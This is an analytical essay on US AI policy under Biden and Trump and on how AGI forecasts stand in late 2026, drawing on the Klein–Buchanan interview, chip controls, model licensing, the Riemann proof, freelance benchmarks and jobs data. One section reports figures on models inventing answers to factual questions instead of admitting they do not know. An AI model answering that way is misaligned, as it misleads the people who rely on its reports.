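Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* reported that the Council of Economic Advisers estimated a fifth of American workers were in jobs highly exposed to AI, and that about half of these, some 16 million people, were at greater risk of being displaced. The council's *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains the method. A government database rates how important each of 41 activities is to each occupation. The council's economists picked 16 activities that AI seemed likely to be good at, and counted an occupation as exposed if these were unusually important to it compared with the other 25. They then looked at how difficult the exposed activities were in each job, and counted workers who did the easier versions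 as vulnerable, on the grounds that AI could replace them more cheaply.

The economists found some support for this. Employment in the vulnerable occupations was already growing more slowly than in the exposed jobs that demanded more skill. But they couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of earlier computers, and they warned that it might be too soon to see any effects from AI.

In their method, the economists assumed that AI would be less likely to replace people who do difficult work and more likely to help them. This is reasonable for AI like that of 2024, but not for AGI as Buchanan defines it, which could do the difficult work too and would leave lawyers as exposed as clerks. So even the study written to prepare the country for AI's effects on jobs did not consider the system that Buchanan expected within a few years.

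The same economists discussed expanded help for displaced workers as an option for the government, but the order didn't create or fund such a programme. Trump's administration has also concentrated on research. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* describes a project to combine public and private data on how AI is changing jobs and skills.

### What was left by late 2026

The table sorts Biden's main measures by what they were for.

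| Measure | Purpose | Whom it bound | Cost to American labs | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Restrain China | Sellers of chips and chip-making tools | Almost none | Kept, but looser for some chips by January 2026 |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Restrain China; keep data centres in America and allied countries | Chip sellers, cloud companies, labs | Limits on where they could send their best models | Scrapped in May 2025 |
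| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Reduce risks between the two countries | Nobody | None | No second round under Biden |
| Company promises, July 2023 | Restrain American labs | Companies that signed, by their word only | Tests that many already did | Never repealed or enforced |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Inform the government about labs; build its expertise | The largest developers; federal agencies | Reports | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
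| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Build government expertise | Nobody | Some staff time | Renamed in 2025, still testing models in 2026 |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Build government expertise | Federal agencies | None | Under review from January 2025 |

The administration did nothing about job losses from AI beyond studies and advice. It also did little to restrain AI labs. The labs' promises were unenforceable, the executive order only required companies to share information, and the diffusion rule was rescinded before companies had to comply with most of it. Only the chip controls stopped anyone from doing something valuable on a large scale.

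Testing of models before release survived, and by the summer of 2026 it had become much stricter than anything Biden had tried. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was extremely good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that invites labs to give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

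Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls, which Biden's officials had used against China, on two models from the American lab Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the administration cleared it for wider release. This account comes from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The centre is a liberal advocacy group critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice.

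Biden's order covered models based on the computing power used to train them, which officials could know in advance but which is only a rough guide to danger. Under Trump's system, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, using classified tests of how well it can hack. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. Measuring danger is better than guessing at it from computing power, but Biden's order also called for tests of dangerous abilities, and it covered biological weapons and self-copying as well as hacking.

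Trump's system is also harder for outsiders to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. Officials finished the detailed rules in August and kept them secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the rules were still unpublished in mid-October, so the public didn't know which models they covered.

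## Why the policy was so modest

In the interview, Klein complained to Buchanan that conversations about AI policy start from the idea that AI may be the most transformative technology in history, then become vague about what to do. As Klein understood Buchanan, the administration had done very little to hold AI back. It had asked companies to share safety data, left everything else voluntary and limited China's access to chips. Klein wondered whether the two sides of the debate disagreed about anything but tone, and he asked Buchanan to reconcile the calm of their conversation with the premise it had started from.

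### Buchanan's answers

Buchanan asked for "intellectual humility". He thought a government has to understand what it is doing, and why, before it acts, so someone could consistently expect a transformative technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. In an email to Marcus, Klein read this as doubt about the remedies rather than the forecast. That reading fits Buchanan's closing remark that he could see which decisions were coming without knowing "what the answer is going to be in 2027". Marcus had first thought Buchanan doubted the date, which would mean the policy was modest because the forecast was uncertain. He accepted that Klein might be right, but still wanted people to be humble about the date too.

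Buchanan treated the chip controls as an exception because he thought they were a good idea in almost any future and would buy the United States time. Later that year he told ChinaTalk that a country that builds a lead over China and then wastes it gets "zero points", not a B-plus for having built it. He was talking about getting AI into the armed forces and spy agencies, but if the chip controls were meant to buy time, it was fair for Klein to ask what the United States should do with it.

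The policy was modest partly because it left the next administration to decide how much to regulate. Buchanan said his colleagues had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute so that their successors could work this out as the technology arrived. That approach is sensible when colleagues are taking over, but risky when the successors may be opponents. The Republican platform had already called Biden's AI order "dangerous", as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

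Buchanan also told ChinaTalk that government should deal with rare disasters, such as bioterrorism, that would affect everyone and that nobody else has an incentive to prevent. He said he would hesitate to go much further, and he didn't want officials telling companies which political opinions their models should express. He had no general objection to safety rules, and Marcus liked his argument in the interview that such rules had been good for the early railways. But Buchanan was proud of how little his own rule required. One chief executive had estimated that complying with the reporting requirement took about one employee-day a year, a figure that could also support Klein's complaint.

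Humility is a good reason not to pass a law whose effects nobody can foresee, but a worse reason not to have plans, since a government can write a plan with little effort and discard it later. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. They want the government to plan for a crisis driven by AI. Buchanan could have had plans for three or four versions of 2027 without knowing which would occur, but his answer to Klein suggests that the White House hadn't written them.

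### What taking AGI seriously would mean

Timothy B. Lee, a former colleague of Klein's, titled his response in Understanding AI "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". He noted that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but asked what that meant. Klein had partly conceded the point before Buchanan spoke. In his introduction, which the media scholar Dave Karpf quotes, Klein said the country wasn't ready "in part because it's not clear what it would mean to prepare". Nobody knew how labour markets would respond, which country would get there first or what AI would mean for war.

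The forum commenter who wanted the government to nationalise or ban AGI development thought that even a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2028 obviously justified decisive action.

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a very different conclusion. In an episode of his own podcast recorded on 7 March, three days after the interview appeared, he asked Klein what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI and suggested, "We should just lay off people, right?" (Conversations with Tyler, *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*, 2025). Cowen meant this only as an early step. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had just eight people at its most inventive, and he thought parts of the government could also run with a few people directing AI systems. He could imagine a foreign aid agency with 350 employees that gave away more money than the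 old one. He argued that half a century of accumulated rules made it so hard to get rid of anyone that reform had to begin with disruption, and that later administrations could rehire where necessary.

Klein replied that you first have to decide what you want the AI to do. In drug development, he said, if AI finds many more promising molecules, testing becomes the bottleneck, and the government will need to make it much easier to get animals and human volunteers for trials. Some offices could shrink while others would have to grow, so he wanted managers to have more freedom to hire, fire and move people. He didn't want mass firings in anticipation of software that nobody had built. "I want to see the thing we are doing the firings for working first," he said, and he doubted that the methods of a three-person company would suit the Social Security Administration in 2027. He also said a government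 that knew what it wanted from foreign aid could create Cowen's leaner aid agency immediately, without AGI.

Klein was more specific than Buchanan. But when someone asked him his own question, he too wanted to decide on the aims, prepare the places where trouble was likely, and put off the drastic step until the technology worked.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, was already firing federal employees. According to UnHerd (2025), Klein said on his podcast that he was surprised how many people involved with the Trump administration saw the firings as related to AI. They thought the government was "too cumbersome" to use the technology. Cowen guessed that perhaps a fifth of them believed this. Klein didn't accept the argument. He knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had been recovering money for scam victims, and he thought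 the government was losing them just as AI was about to make scams easier.

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, published on 18 March, the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that this kind of destruction follows naturally from believing that AGI is close. Someone who expects a data centre full of geniuses by 2027 has little reason to preserve the agencies that fund human scientists. Farrell had told a person close to DOGE that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would weaken America. He paraphrased the reply as "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." He made the case again in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*.

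Farrell's evidence about motives is thin. He relies partly on one unnamed person, and plenty of people wanted a smaller government long before they heard of AGI. But he is right that belief in AGI can lead to very different policies. The forum commenter would have nationalised the labs or shut them down, while Cowen would have laid off civil servants. Another reader of the interview thought that Vice President JD Vance expected AI to be extremely powerful and still wanted no safety measures. So a sceptic can't assume that officials who believed in AGI would have restrained the labs.

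### The complaint that Biden did too much

Klein reminded Buchanan that the administration also had critics on the other side, especially the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had raised his objection before most of Biden's AI policy existed. In July 2023, he said on a podcast covered by Fortune (2023) that big companies wanted regulation because it would give them a "government-protected cartel". Sacks later said much the same of Anthropic.

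By late 2024, Marc Andreessen was blaming the officials themselves. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that people in the Biden administration had advised him not to bother with AI start-ups, because the administration would not let such companies succeed. When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen said, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" The exchange appears in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he accused Biden's people of "seething contempt" for the technology industry.

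The administration did nothing close to this to American developers. No start-up needed permission to build a model, and hardly any were big enough to have to report on one. Andreessen was complaining about what he thought officials intended. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, remembered their attitude as milder. According to Techdirt, Horowitz said the White House thought it knew that start-ups wouldn't be important and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That is a prediction about cost, which Andreessen may have heard as a threat. Both men invest in start-ups and supported Trump, so neither is a neutral witness.

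If Andreessen remembers correctly, his account is evidence that officials took powerful AI seriously. They would have had no reason to plan for a few companies under tight government control if they had thought AI was mostly hype. On his account, their policy was modest only because they hadn't yet carried out their plans.

Sam Altman's position also shows why it is risky to infer beliefs from policies. In late 2024, an interviewer asked Altman, himself a critic of Biden's AI regulation, about Andreessen's accusations. Altman said he was calling for rules only on "new and untested" activity at the frontier. He didn't think AI systems had huge safety implications yet, but he didn't think they were "wildly far away" from it, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman has an obvious interest in light rules. Still, few people have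 predicted AGI more loudly, and he was asking for something close to what Biden's officials did.

### From modest action to weak belief

The modest policy is strong evidence that officials didn't expect AGI soon only if officials who did expect it would probably have done more. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that they expected it, and assume that officials who doubted it would have produced a modest policy 95% of the time. If believers would have done so only 10% of the time, the modest policy should lower your estimate to about 10%. If believers would have done so 70% of the time because they faced so many other obstacles, your estimate should fall only to about 42%.

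Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a great deal stops officials from acting on forecasts of AGI. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) imagines a senior official who starts the day with a land war in Europe, the threat of inflation, a looming collision with China and seventeen groups plotting attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the official that something like a god will arrive in two years. The official asks around and finds that some experts think AI is bullshit, some think it matters enormously and shouldn't be regulated, and some think it will probably kill everyone.

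Every remedy on Clark's list makes enemies. Export controls cost a large industry money. A new institute takes staff or funds from something else. To get voluntary promises, officials must negotiate with companies that have more staff working on the problem and much better information, and critics will then accuse them of selling out. Passing a law uses up favours from a whole coalition. If all this works, officials have delayed a catastrophe that most voters never heard about, and they can't prove they did. Clark works for a company that stricter rules would bind, which may make it easier for him to forgive officials who go slowly, though he says he isn't making excuses for them.

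Buchanan's own experience supports Clark. He told ChinaTalk that for basically the whole time he was in the White House, staff couldn't use the new AI tools on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Klein called it "slightly damning" that the administration hadn't used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write confidential memos. Marcus thought this remark was the low point of the interview, because any language model is presumably a security risk. Either way, Buchanan had tried to improve access and found it "a heavy lift", so he plainly didn't lack the tools because he doubted they worked. If the administration struggled to give its own AI adviser a chatbot, it could easily have failed to do harder things it wanted to do.

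Congress was also an obstacle to some stronger policies. Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, so a licensing law would then have needed their votes. Congress had earlier passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, with support from both parties. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this was "not an AGI-focused policy at all", and that a person could support it without believing in very powerful AI. Congress had enough votes to support domestic chipmaking, but there was no sign of enough votes to restrain the companies that used the chips. The divided Congress explains why no such law passed, but not why officials had no detailed proposal ready in case the politics changed.

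The president's powers were limited too, since he had to rely on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Buchanan also complained that AI "doesn't fit in jurisdictional boundaries", so no single department was clearly in charge of it. But this excuse looks weaker than it did in 2025. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department used export controls to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn, which showed how far a determined administration could stretch existing law. Biden's lawyers would have found this harder, because in 2023 they had no comparably dangerous model to cite as a justification.

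Governments don't always respond to a dangerous model with compulsory rules. In September 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing Astra, which OpenAI was about to release and which was the first model the company had rated "critical" for its hacking ability. In a public interview with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the review a "productive process". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the review was voluntary, though critics of the wider system doubt that a company could really refuse. Officials who rely on voluntary measures may therefore still understand how capable AI is.

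Competition with China best explains why the policy was tough on Chinese buyers and easy on American labs. In July 2023 Andreessen told Rogan that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington (Fortune, 2023). In one, the government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, but the conversation went very differently once somebody mentioned China. An official who expected AGI by 2029 and feared China would build it first had good reason to cut off China's chip supply and leave American labs alone, but one who thought AGI was decades away and worried about Chinese missiles could have chosen the same policy.

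One believer in AGI started with a similar list of policies. Mark Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, called AGI the defining challenge of the era, greater than nuclear weapons, and thought there might be only three years left to act. He proposed export controls, faster military adoption of AI, more openness between companies and government, and diplomacy with China. Biden's officials had at least started on all four. Beall wanted much greater urgency and would have accepted nationalisation if it became necessary, but he didn't propose it as a first step.

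Marcus and Buchanan disagree about whether the chip controls make sense without AGI. Buchanan is right that they can, since officials justified them by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which also need fast chips. But a forecast of AGI makes a lead in computing power look far more valuable, and Marcus fairly asks what a six-month lead would achieve if rivals can copy almost any model. The controls were probably useful either way, and much more useful if AGI was close.

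### Chip controls or licensing: an example

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how an official's forecast should affect policy. Suppose the government has time and political support for only one of two policies. Chip controls are worth 10 to the country if AGI comes soon and 2 if it doesn't. Strict licensing, under which no company may train or release a very powerful model without permission, is worth 30 if AGI comes soon, because it might prevent a disaster. If AGI doesn't come soon, licensing is worth −20, because it holds back useful products and protects big companies from start-ups.

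Call the probability of AGI soon *p*. The average value of each policy is then:

Chip controls: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

Licensing: 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 20

The two are equal when 42*p* = 22, which makes *p* about 52%. Above that, licensing is better.

| Chance of AGI soon | Chip controls | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | −15 |
| 30% | 4.4 | −5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 10 |
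| 90% | 9.2 | 25 |

An official who gives AGI a 10% chance and one who gives it 50% should both choose chip controls, so nobody could infer an official's estimate from the policy. Sullivan, who called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility", could have held any estimate in that range.

Buchanan's choice is harder to explain, because he thought AGI was likely. At 60%, he should have preferred licensing on these numbers. But the numbers are based on the assumption that licensing would work. Suppose that if AGI comes soon, licensing has only an even chance of helping, and otherwise does as much harm as if AGI hadn't come. Its expected value if AGI comes soon is then halfway between 30 and −20, which is 5. Chip controls are worth 10 in that case, so they are the better choice even for someone certain that AGI is coming soon.

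There are good reasons to think early licensing rules might go wrong. Regulators in 2024 would probably have tested a model before release and then approved it. If later models keep learning as they work, by changing the numbers inside them, a test before release will reveal little about what they can do six months later. Rules also tend to last, because companies and officials organise their work around them. This is roughly Buchanan's argument for humility, and it doesn't depend on doubting his forecast.

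At a 10% chance of AGI, licensing beats chip controls only if licensing is worth more than 208 when AGI comes soon, about seven times the figure in the example. Someone who thinks strict control could save everyone's life might value it far more highly than that. The forum commenter and a cautious official could therefore agree about how likely AGI was but disagree about how bad it would be.

Governments can adopt more than one policy. If licensing and chip controls don't interfere with each other, licensing only has to be better than doing nothing, which it is above 40% on the original numbers. The 52% threshold matters only when officials have to choose between the two policies, as Clark thinks they usually do.

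The example also leaves out the option of waiting. An administration can start with chip controls, watch how AI develops and bring in licensing once the danger is clearer. Buchanan said he had left his successors to do roughly that. But waiting works only if the government can move quickly later. Buchanan's group began pushing for chip controls in 2021 and had backing from the top of the White House, but the controls didn't take effect until October 2022. If AGI arrived in 2028, a government that waited until 2027 to start on licensing could easily be too late.

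The most important omission is inexpensive preparation. Marcus would have put some of the money and attention into research on other approaches to AI, in case language models turned out to be the wrong ones, and was disappointed that the interview hardly touched on research. Such research would make sense whether AGI was near or far, and so would plans for job losses. Officials could have drafted a law to extend unemployment pay, ready to pass if office jobs started to disappear quickly. If such a plan is worth 5 when AGI comes soon and wastes 1 when it doesn't, it is worth having whenever the chance of AGI coming soon is more than one in six, or about 17%.

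Other ideas were easy to find. In a 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed collecting better data on AI and jobs, and whether to subsidise the hiring of junior staff. Collecting data is cheap, though subsidies could be expensive. Biden's officials had commissioned studies of displaced workers but no plan of this kind.

A likely explanation for the lack of a contingency plan for jobs is that the people who expected AGI were not the people responsible for jobs. Buchanan's group worked mainly on chips, China and national security, and by his own account even their thinking about how AI would change the spy agencies had got no further than "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer". If belief in imminent AGI had been common across the White House, somebody on the domestic side would probably have asked for a plan. The usual explanations for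 modest policy don't account for its absence, because writing a plan requires no vote in Congress or new legal power and gives China no advantage, and doubt about the right remedy is a reason to draft several plans.

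## How the forecast stands in December 2026

Klein's two to three years end between March 2027 and March 2028. Buchanan's deadline, the end of the presidential term, is 20 January 2029. By early December 2026, 21 of Buchanan's roughly 46 months had passed.

Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made that claim about GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. Marcus (2026) disputed it in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus was right by Buchanan's definition, because the best systems still fail at a great deal of ordinary paid work, though much less of it than a year ago.

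### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it.

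Hardly anyone expected a proof this soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved", though Claude had made progress on a related one. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI would need several more years. He advised against being sure, since AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz.

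In mathematics, AI has gone well past the human-level ability Buchanan predicted, by doing something no person had managed in 167 years.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had much to do with AGI. One of his reasons is that Alpöge guided the work for months, which nobody would have needed to do if AGI existed. This argument is weak because a system could match human professionals at nearly everything and still be unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis alone, just as those professionals were. Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

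Marcus's other reason is much better. Claude could rely on Lean to reject false steps, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have no comparable tools. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or get a company's tax return right, and "almost any cognitive task" has to include tasks like those.

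Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. The comparison goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and do freelance work. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus roughly agree about where the methods work, but disagree about how many real-world problems are of that kind.

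### Freelance projects

Breadth matters more to the forecast, and the Remote Labor Index is the most useful measure of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people were paid to do, and evaluators compare each result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

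Human level is somewhere above 50%, not 100%. If two equally good designers did every project, the second would equal or beat the first at least half the time, and more often if the evaluators called many ties. A score of 41.3% is therefore closer to human level than it looks.

The best agent's odds of success rose from 1 to 39 (a score of 2.5%) to about 27 to 39 (41.3%) in about a year, a 27-fold increase. Reaching 90%, or 351 to 39, would take another 13-fold increase. At last year's pace, the best agent would score only about two-thirds by March 2027, when Klein's two years are up, but would pass 90% well before March 2028. It could improve at well under half that pace and still reach 90% by Buchanan's deadline.

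That is the best single piece of evidence for Buchanan, and it rests on two points. The remaining projects may also be harder in ways the earlier ones weren't. An average of 41.3% could come from agents that succeed at about two in five projects in every trade, or from agents that do nearly everything in some trades and almost nothing in others. The second pattern would be worse for a forecast about "almost any" task, because agents could stop improving in the easy trades before they started improving in the hard ones.

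A freelance project also comes with a brief and ends when the client receives the file, so an agent could score 90% on the index and still lack what people learn over months in a job.

### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on work inside a single organisation, which is closer to a real job. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026.

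OpenAI's researchers chose which of their tasks to hand over to these agents, so the trend in the success rate is hard to interpret. If researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of that work, the rate will rise even without better agents. But researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work, and then the rate would understate the improvement.

If METR's trend line is extended to October 2026 at one doubling every seven months, a model should complete software tasks of about seven hours half the time. OpenAI's agents were completing slightly under half of research tasks of around three hours, so real research seems to lag behind tidy software tasks by about one doubling. If the agents' limit is now three hours and doubles at the same rate, it will be a little over 40 hours in January 2029. That is about a week's work, far short of METR's one-month milestone.

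But this comparison may understate the agents' abilities, because METR timed newcomers to each project. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" refers to its own staff, an outsider might need days for the same tasks, and the agents would be ahead of METR's trend.

Success also varied by type of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Technical staff at the same company do both kinds of work, so success rates probably vary more across the whole economy.

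Outside researchers have instead tested agents on whole research projects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which agents built on the leading models wrote research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. An agent that can do half of the three-hour tasks in a project is evidently still far from able to do the project, which also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing and noticing when the results don't make sense.

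### Guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions to measure how often they make up answers. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model doesn't get right. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrongly. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50%, it gave 20 wrong answers and declined to answer 20 times, so it was wrong on a fifth of all the questions.

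The figures differ widely between companies. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), from a few weeks earlier, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 11% and 4%.

The 59% rate is evidence against the claim that reliability has been solved, because it means the model invented an answer more often than it admitted not knowing one. An accountant who did that would lose her clients. The 4% rate suggests that the fault isn't inherent to language models, as a reader of Marcus's 2025 writing might have concluded, though a model can also get a low rate by declining to answer too readily. Buchanan's forecast requires a single system that is broadly capable and also declines to answer when it doesn't know, and these figures don't establish that any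 company has built one.

### Which of Marcus's four abilities are still missing

Of the four abilities, applying an abstract rule to unfamiliar cases looks most different now. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small puzzle worlds it hasn't seen before and leaves it to discover how they work. Marcus quotes the test's organisers as saying that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with special software connecting it to the test, and did better than people on 96% of the levels. He said the open question was how robust this ability is, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

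Reasoning reliably with abstractions is harder to score. A valid proof of 17.4 million lines contains a great deal of correct reasoning, but Lean caught the mistakes made along the way, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many there were. Claude can reason reliably about mathematics with a proof checker, but there is much less evidence that it can reason reliably in areas where no checker exists.

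Judging by their guessing, some of the best models still lack the third ability, keeping track of particular people and things without making up facts about them. In March 2025 Marcus doubted that the problem would go "from 33% hallucinations" to almost none overnight. He was citing a different test, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the current one, but he was right that the problem wouldn't vanish quickly. This year's headline results provide little direct evidence of how well models understand complicated grammar and meaning. But a model that can do two-fifths of freelance projects must understand most of what clients write, which is some evidence that this kind of understanding was never the main obstacle.

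Of the four, one has largely arrived, at least in puzzles, another has arrived where a computer can check the work, a third is plainly unfinished, and the fourth is uncertain. Marcus had thought roughly this kind of uneven progress was most likely. He had also thought that replacing the best humans within a few years was "Not going to happen", which now looks probably wrong in mathematics.

In the puzzle worlds, Astra writes itself compact symbolic notes on the state of the game and what each control does, then reasons from them. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI would need symbolic models of this kind, and he found the method "extraordinarily vindicating". It does vindicate his theory of what was missing, but it also weakens his case that AGI is far off. He had based that case on how slow the search for a principled solution would be, and a commercial lab found at least part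 of one within 18 months.

### What Marcus says now

Marcus has become less certain about the technology, though more certain about the money. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have "no generality whatsoever" outside mathematics. This is a much weaker position than "almost zero chance". He complained, reasonably, that nobody could tell which description was right because OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed.

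By November, Marcus's main argument was financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) pointed to falling prices, fierce competition and a reported $10 billion spent on developing one family of Claude models. He acknowledged "an argument that things are improving" but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Buchanan's definition does not include profits, but a forecast that was on course could still fail if investors lose patience in 2027 and the labs are left with less computing power than the trend requires.

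Read's argument about hype has also become harder to ignore. He said that insiders have a poor record of predicting dates, but he didn't list their failures. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) supplies one. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

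At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet, still open, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of that year. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if he does, so Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair to him.

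Four tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two need an expert: writing a legal brief without inventing any cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four need the most gifted people alive, and include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. A system that did all six easier tasks would still have to do two of these for Brundage to win. The bet's conditions are therefore much harder to meet than those of Buchanan's forecast, which doesn't mention prize-quality work. Buchanan was almost certainly right if Brundage wins, and may have been right even if Brundage loses.

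In September, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", which seems low. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Another is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, though the judges would want 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different fields. His estimate is easier to defend for the tasks involving books and screenplays.

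### Jobs, and the case for slow change

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) adds that hiring had stalled and that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than the month before. The government estimates the unemployment rate from a monthly survey of households. The rate is the number of people who have no job and have recently looked for one, as a share of everyone who is working or looking. It excludes people who have given up looking and doesn't measure the quality of jobs.

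A rate of 4.0% is low, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that employers will be slow to put AI to use. But the evidence is weak, because the best agent could do only one freelance project in 40 as recently as October 2025, and employers have had little time to respond to anything better.

The two men restated their position on 10 November with a third author, Rishi Bommasani, when they announced a new research organisation. They chart the debate on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow it down. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously, while people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously and think too few others do.

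The group's position has changed less than its new wording suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already treated AI as transformative, and the group still expects people and organisations to set the pace of change. But it now concedes more about the technology. It expects AI's capabilities "to continue improving quickly", and it wants to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. It takes that possibility seriously without assuming it will happen.

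Their main technical claim is that a "growing chasm" separates what AI can do when success is easy to verify from what it can do when it isn't. The Riemann proof and the rejected papers fit this claim. The Remote Labor Index fits less well, because its score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% even though nobody can verify a logo or an animation the way Lean verifies a proof. That rise suggests AI is improving fast at open-ended work, though perhaps more slowly than at work that is easy to verify.

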